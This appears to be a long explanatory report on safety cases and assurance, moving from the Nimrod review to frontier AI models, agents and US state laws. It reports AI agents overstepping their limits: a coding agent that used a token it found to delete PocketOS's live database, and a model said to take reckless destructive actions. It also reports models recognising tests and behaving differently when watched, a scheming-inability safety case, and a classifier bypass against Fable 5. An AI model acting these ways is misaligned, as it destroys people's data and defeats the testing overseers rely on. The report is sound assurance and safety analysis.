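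The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because many of those years came before BAE's predecessor added the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989 and before the RAF began flying the aircraft much harder in the late 1990s.

In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety". The people who wrote them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write its case, and few people there knew it existed.

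The *Nimrod Review* (2009) recommended that safety cases be shorter, written in-house with the help of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases". In a statement two months later, Haddon-Cave welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues say the MOD considered and rejected risk cases. Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly.

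The Nimrod's safety case contained enough information to stop the approval. Nobody should have accepted its top claim with a hazard still open, because an open hazard is an unresolved defeater. Renaming the safety case or improving its diagrams would not have helped people who did not read the reports.

### Keeping a case honest

Developers who write a safety case for their own system know which conclusion they want. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that this motivated reasoning invites confirmation bias, overconfidence and groupthink. Assurance 2.0 tries to counter these problems by having people search for defeaters and build counter-cases, structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion. A case remains incomplete until the developers have resolved each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining risk.

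Counting resolved defeaters is a poor measure of progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the total. Suppose developers have resolved two of four defeaters, and the other two are serious. If they add ten trivial defeaters and dismiss them all, the score rises from 2 out of 4 to 12 out of 14, but the two serious ones remain unresolved. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording each defeater's severity and the reason for including or dismissing it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

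Independent review is another safeguard, but QinetiQ's role shows that hiring a separate company is not enough. Reviewers have to examine the evidence and be able to reject the case. British nuclear regulators also want the independent team to run its own checks, preferably with different methods.

Developers also need to update the safety case during service. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that UL 4600 requires measurements that reveal when a safety case no longer holds. For instance, the landing aid's operator could count landings towards a low sun and alert the developers if there are more than the tests assumed. Such indicators can reveal a problem too late. Waymo's remote staff usually answered promptly, so their average response time would probably have looked healthy until the afternoon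 of the blackout. Ratiu and colleagues propose additional indicators to check whether the original ones are working as expected.

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth the trouble. Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is the purpose of a safety case. They think AI developers have invited the criticism by writing cases mainly to justify release, after making the important design decisions.

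### The external review of a DeepMind safety case

In April 2026, a team from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London published a review of a Google DeepMind safety case. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Its evidence came mainly from capability tests.

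*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months assessing the case using Assurance 2.0. Each first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. They then checked its scope and logic, listed defeaters, analysed for themselves how the model could cause harm, and built three counter-cases. They approached the case as if trying to show that the model was unsafe to release, to offset the developers' bias.

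The top claim was too vague to check. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the system included the model's tools and memory.

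The evidence was narrower than it looked because nine of the eleven tests in one group measured essentially the same skill, so the reviewers counted the group as about three distinct tests. DeepMind had also relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' best counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Another of their examples, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, does not meet their own definition of severe harm.

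The counter-case with the widest implications is that product tests alone cannot justify releasing a system that could cause severe harm. Developers also need evidence about their processes and their organisation. The reviewers identify four gaps, and consider any one of them enough to undermine the case:

- Without controlled changes and repeated tests, results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next.
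- Without an independent check of the testing software, a good result may come from a flaw in the test.
- Unless someone has the authority to stop a release, commercial pressure can override safety concerns.
- The case also depends on the competence of the people who write it. DeepMind's researchers called some of their own thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", which the reviewers think should have been dealt with before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

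The accidents described earlier support this argument. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after an update, and the Nimrod's case failed because of how people wrote and approved it. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because the engines passed their tests.

Process evidence can become paperwork too. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases checked the process and neglected the substance. A company could have a complete change log and a well-staffed safety committee and still release a dangerous model, so process evidence has to supplement tests of the product.

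The reviewers did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe. They could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on release or wrote it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release decision. DeepMind may also have unpublished process evidence. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

### R-BED: missing evidence as an unresolved claim

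Barrett and colleagues also want developers to state how long a safety case is valid and which changes would invalidate it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a November proposal from an independent researcher, offers rules for this. Under these rules, evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, population, conditions and period that the test covered. The configuration includes the model's prompts, tools and permissions.

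Under these rules, each claim is supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. If nobody has looked for a harm, a lack of reports leaves the claim about it unresolved. A system may not go into full use while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

Srivastava's example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The upper limits in the table are the highest failure rates consistent with the results, based on a 95% confidence interval.

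| Claim | Test | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a note cannot make the agent attempt an excessive refund | 20 such notes | 3 attempts | Refuted |
| The server lets through at most 10% of excessive refunds | 25 forced attempts | None completed; upper limit 13.7% | Unresolved |
| The same, after engineers added an independent check on the server | 60 forced attempts | None completed; upper limit 6.0% | Supported |
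| No unauthorised refund is ever completed | No data from realistic use | None | Unresolved |

The unresolved claim in the last row blocks full release. The agent may handle 5% of requests for 30 days, with the server check in place to stop excessive refunds.

The threshold in this example depends on whether the calculation uses a one-sided limit or a two-sided interval, and Srivastava is inconsistent about which to use. The table uses a two-sided interval, which requires 36 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 10%. Elsewhere the paper uses a one-sided limit and says that 29 are enough. A claim with 30 clean trials would therefore be supported under the one-sided limit but unresolved under the two-sided interval.

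When part of a system changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that part. In the example, a major change to the model invalidates the evidence about excessive refunds, so the claim it supports becomes unresolved again. A small edit to the prompt has no effect, because none of the evidence lists the prompt as critical.

That rule looks too lenient for claims about a model's own behaviour. In Karvonen and colleagues' earlier experiment, renaming two parameters in a prompt almost eliminated a mistake, and an equally small edit could introduce one. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules also do not account for many small changes adding up.

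Srivastava acknowledges other limits of the proposal. Nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions, and its author is not an independent judge of it. Teams can list only the paths to harm that they can imagine, and safeguards that share code, data or a supplier may fail together. A record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The amount of work needed to maintain these records for a large system is also unknown.

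## Applying these practices to general-purpose models and AI agents

The top claim of a safety case specifies a use and an environment. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single use because its developer offers it for many tasks without listing them in advance. One response is to assess each use separately, but AI developers have mostly chosen to test their models for a few dangerous abilities and restrict access to those abilities.

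### Assessing one use at a time

Khlaaf argues that evaluating the safety of a general-purpose model is "intractable" without an operational design domain, because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks. The consequences of the same weakness can also vary by use. An invented drug name is harmless in a novel but could injure a patient if it appears in a discharge letter. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and thinks it unproductive to insist on first solving the problem for every conceivable task.

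Her domain has five categories. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads patients' messages and medical records and drafts replies for a nurse to approve. The categories would bring out hazards such as these:

| Category | Entries for the hospital assistant | Example of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Application: the field and the task | Human health; routine messages to one clinic | A message describing a heart attack arrives among the routine ones |
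| Users and agents: everyone who uses the system, appears in its data or checks it | Patients, nurses, relatives named in records | A busy nurse approves drafts without reading them |
| Vector: the part of the system through which harm can arise or spread | Message box, records database, model, hospital software | A message contains text that the model follows as an instruction |
| Protected characteristics: traits such as age, race or disability | Pregnancy, age, language | A dose that suits most adults is wrong in pregnancy |
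| Assets: what the organisation could lose | Medical records, nurses' time | A draft includes another patient's test results |

Assessors have to consider every category, even one that does not look risky, and then grade the risk of each hazard.

Khlaaf also wants them to define each person's role in the system. She lists nine possible roles for a "human in the loop", including correcting mistakes, slowing a process down and being accountable for the result. If the nurse's role is to correct medical errors, the hospital has to provide enough time and access to the patient's record. A nurse who is there only to be accountable will not make the drafts any safer.

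Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application, eight kinds of user, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets. Choosing one entry from each list gives 108,528 combinations, or 6,384 for a single field. She does not ask anyone to test them all, but the possibilities multiply quickly even with coarse lists.

The taxonomy is more useful for raising questions than for setting limits. A pilot can check whether visibility is at least 6 km, but a nurse cannot tell from the term "human health" whether a particular message is inside the domain. The hospital would have to add conditions that people can check, such as adult patients only, two languages and no messages about new symptoms. Applying the last condition automatically would probably require another model, which can also make mistakes.

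### Testing for dangerous abilities

The alternative is to start from possible harms instead of intended uses. Developers identify the worst things anyone could do with a model, such as making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and test whether the model can help. If a model cannot do something, it cannot do it in any application, so one good test covers every use. This approach also addresses misuse by attackers, who will not stay within a stated domain as a hospital can promise to do.

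Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to restrict its use. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its large increase in capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive security work, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

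In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

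The arrangement is a runtime monitor with a fallback. Anthropic deliberately set it to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this extra caution a "safety margin". Engineers can calculate the margin on a reactor's trip setting in degrees, but no comparable scale measures how close a request is to being dangerous.

Amazon researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. It says weaker models could do the same things, so the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. A retrained classifier now blocks the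 technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Before the launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. By the 3/p rule, 1,000 hours without a success rule out only success rates above about one per 333 hours, and only for attackers who resemble the testers. Ten full-time attackers would work 333 hours within a week. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such technique, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them first.

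A fallback model also has to stay weaker than the model it stands in for. In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a later model in the line that supplies Fable's fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the card, so Opus 5.5 needed strong safeguards of its own.

### What access limits leave undefined

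Limits like these mark where a model is too dangerous to use. They do not mark where it works well enough.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier in August, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 now answers more questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and helps healthcare professionals more with clinical tasks. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. The announcement gives no error rate for the clinical answers. A hospital can conclude that the answers are unlikely to help someone make a weapon, but it still has to check whether they are accurate.

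The thresholds for dangerous abilities are not always clear either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model fell short of the upper biology threshold, but complains that nobody has said what result would have crossed it. The DeepMind safety case described earlier also relied on capability tests and had a similar problem with vague claims.

Even a numerical threshold needs a margin for uncertainty. In its assessment of how far Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic noted that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz cites a November estimate from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly three. If engineers treated a doubling as a safety limit, they would put the trip setting below it to allow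 for uncertainty, as they do for a reactor, and an estimate of 1.9 would already be past that setting.

### Why validation is harder

The best practical argument for assessing one use at a time is that it saves reviewing time. Patients can type anything into a hospital's AI assistant, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge each answer. Suppose the assistant serves 20 departments in ten languages and handles 15 kinds of request, which makes 3,000 combinations. To show that under 1% of answers are harmful in each combination, testers need about 300 answers per combination, none of them harmful, or 900,000 in total. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 30,000 hours. If the hospital limits the assistant to one department, two languages and three kinds of request, there are six combinations, and the review takes 60 hours.

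Frequent updates can make validation results out of date. A hospital that built its assistant on Fable 5 at its launch on 9 June would have lost access to the model three days later, for 19 days. Fable 5.1 was out by September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another version on 9 November.

Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology requests to its fallback. If this happened to 90% of the hospital's messages, and the August update cut that share by 85%, to 13.5%, then 76.5% of the messages would move from the fallback to Fable 5. The hospital would have changed nothing, but its June tests would mostly have measured the fallback, which would now answer few of its messages.

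Professional testers also had trouble telling which model had done a task. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out. One safeguard was at first invisible to users. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it would make Fable 5 less effective, without switching to another model, to hinder people who use it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who did not know about the safeguard could mistake its effect for a weakness in the model.

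Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In its Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and adds that the model does not always put this awareness into words. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and testers have to allow for this. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of about 0.2%. Only one test in five provides evidence about real use, so a claim that would otherwise need 300 trials needs 1,500. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. Testers also cannot reliably correct for this, because they don't know how many tests the model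 recognised without saying so.

Unlike the developer, the hospital can run the assistant in silent mode on real messages, which contain no signs of an artificial test. Silent mode works less well for an agent, an AI system that takes several steps with tools to reach a goal, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. If the agent cannot act, its later steps are no longer realistic.

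### Permissions as an agent's operating limit

Permissions and tool access are the most practical operating limits for an agent, because its operator can list the actions it may take but not everything it might read. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whatever the model produces. The Mythos 5 system card reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, so some such limit is necessary. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that it represents these actions as transgressive while taking them.

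PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses, lost its database in this way in April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's cloud provider Railway, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. Railway's system accepted the command as it would have from a person. The company later recovered the data.

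Several ordinary limits were missing:

- **Scope.** The founder of PocketOS, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says the token was meant for managing internet domains. It had authority over the whole account.
- **Delay.** Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions by program took effect at once.
- **Separate backups.** The same command removed the backups on the volume, which is a common-cause failure.

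Railway (2026) now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs as well. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway is also reassessing how narrowly customers can limit a token's permissions. These changes would also limit the damage from a careless employee or a faulty script. They are better evidence about the cause than the agent's "confession", since a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong.

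A less well-documented case followed in October, when an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server.

For the hospital assistant, the permissions might look like this:

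| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record of the patient who wrote | Allowed | The assistant needs it for the reply |
| Read other patients' records | No access | The task does not require it |
| Draft a reply | Allowed | A nurse can correct it |
| Send a reply | Only after a nurse approves | Nobody can take back advice that a patient has followed |
| Book an appointment | Allowed, up to 20 a day | Staff can cancel a wrong booking |
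| Change a prescription or delete a record | No access | A mistake could injure a patient |

How strict a limit should be depends mainly on whether people can undo the action in time. The records system has to enforce the agent's permissions, because an instruction to the agent, like the limit in Tesla's manual, doesn't prevent a violation. In practice, the PocketOS agent was limited only by which tokens it could reach, whatever its task.

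Permissions do not make the drafts correct, and they can allow actions that are safe separately but harmful together. An agent allowed to read a private record and send messages can leak the record, even if its task requires both actions. The nurse's approval guards against this only if the nurse checks the message's recipient and contents.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which raises the question of who is responsible for the safety of the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the programmers could not message one another. The researchers used five Claude models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30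 times.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. Both goals were impossible together. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, and the lowest possible average cost was

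(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A good result from a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave, and neither does a good result from a team on a different task.

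Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, found harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. The table shows each arrangement's average gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, before and after adjusting statistically for those three behaviours.

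| Arrangement | Gain, in points | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program, with authority to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which set requirements for the whole system, before dividing up the work. Most of the gain from the safety lead disappears after the adjustment, so the lead seems to work by getting someone to test and fix the program. The gain from the document hardly changes, so the document probably works by making every agent more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety.

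Combining the lead and the document was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in this task, and consistently explained part of it only with Opus 4.7. In a third set of tests, teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

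A safety lead could raise the safety score by spending more, without building a better program, because a program that treated every patient would catch every sepsis case. The study is also limited to one company's models. Still, its remedies are familiar from safety engineering. They include writing down the requirement for the whole system and giving someone the authority to enforce it. A hospital that uses several agents should also test them together.

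### Who must supply the evidence

Three US states have passed laws on the developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, compares their main duties:

| Law | In force | What large developers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
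| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require independent audits of these developers. Audits come closest to the independent checks that nuclear regulators demand, but their value will depend on whether auditors examine the models or only the paperwork.

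The laws follow the capability-testing approach. California's law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A wrong dose for one patient is far below that level, and the PocketOS deletion would probably not count as a critical incident either. California also requires developers to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. This is the closest the laws come to requiring a written domain, but a developer can comply with a very broad description.

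None of the three laws requires a hospital to show that its assistant is safe, although other rules, such as those for medical devices, may apply. In practice, the developer and the hospital must each provide part of the evidence. Only the developer can test the model for dangerous abilities, identify each version and warn customers about changes, including changes to safeguards. The hospital is the only one that can define the use, set the permissions, test the assistant on its own patients' messages and check that nurses catch mistakes. It cannot know that its tests are out of date unless the developer tells it about updates, which a contract could require.

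### Whether assurance is too slow or too costly

One objection is that aviation's methods are too slow for AI. The committee writing aviation's machine-learning standard began in 2019 and still has only a draft, while Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. Anthropic also says that perfecting Fable 5's biology classifier before launch would have delayed the model, and its benefits to users, by weeks or months.

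Limits can also speed up a release. In the same launch, Anthropic first blocked almost all biology requests, then relaxed the limit when it had a better classifier. Aviation regulators do something similar when they approve a system for clear weather first. A crude limit is often quick to set, and the permissions that would have protected PocketOS's data are routine.

The amount of validation work can also depend on how much harm a failure could cause, as it does with aviation's assurance levels. An assistant that suggests newsletter titles needs little more than a person to read its suggestions, while one that drafts medical advice needs the tests described above.

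The time needed for review is a more serious problem for organisations that use these models. If a hospital repeats its 60-hour review after each of six updates a year, it spends 360 hours annually, and 1,000 hospitals doing the same would spend 360,000. Developers could reduce this work by saying what each update affects, and hospitals could share test cases. Hospitals would still need some local tests, since the same sepsis model required very different alert thresholds in different health systems.

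The objection is strongest against requirements for failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing. If an open-ended assistant controlled a drug pump without supervision, a hospital might want a failure rate as low as aviation's strictest target. Aviation regulators currently keep machine learning out of functions held to that target, and a hospital can likewise deny the assistant access to the pump.
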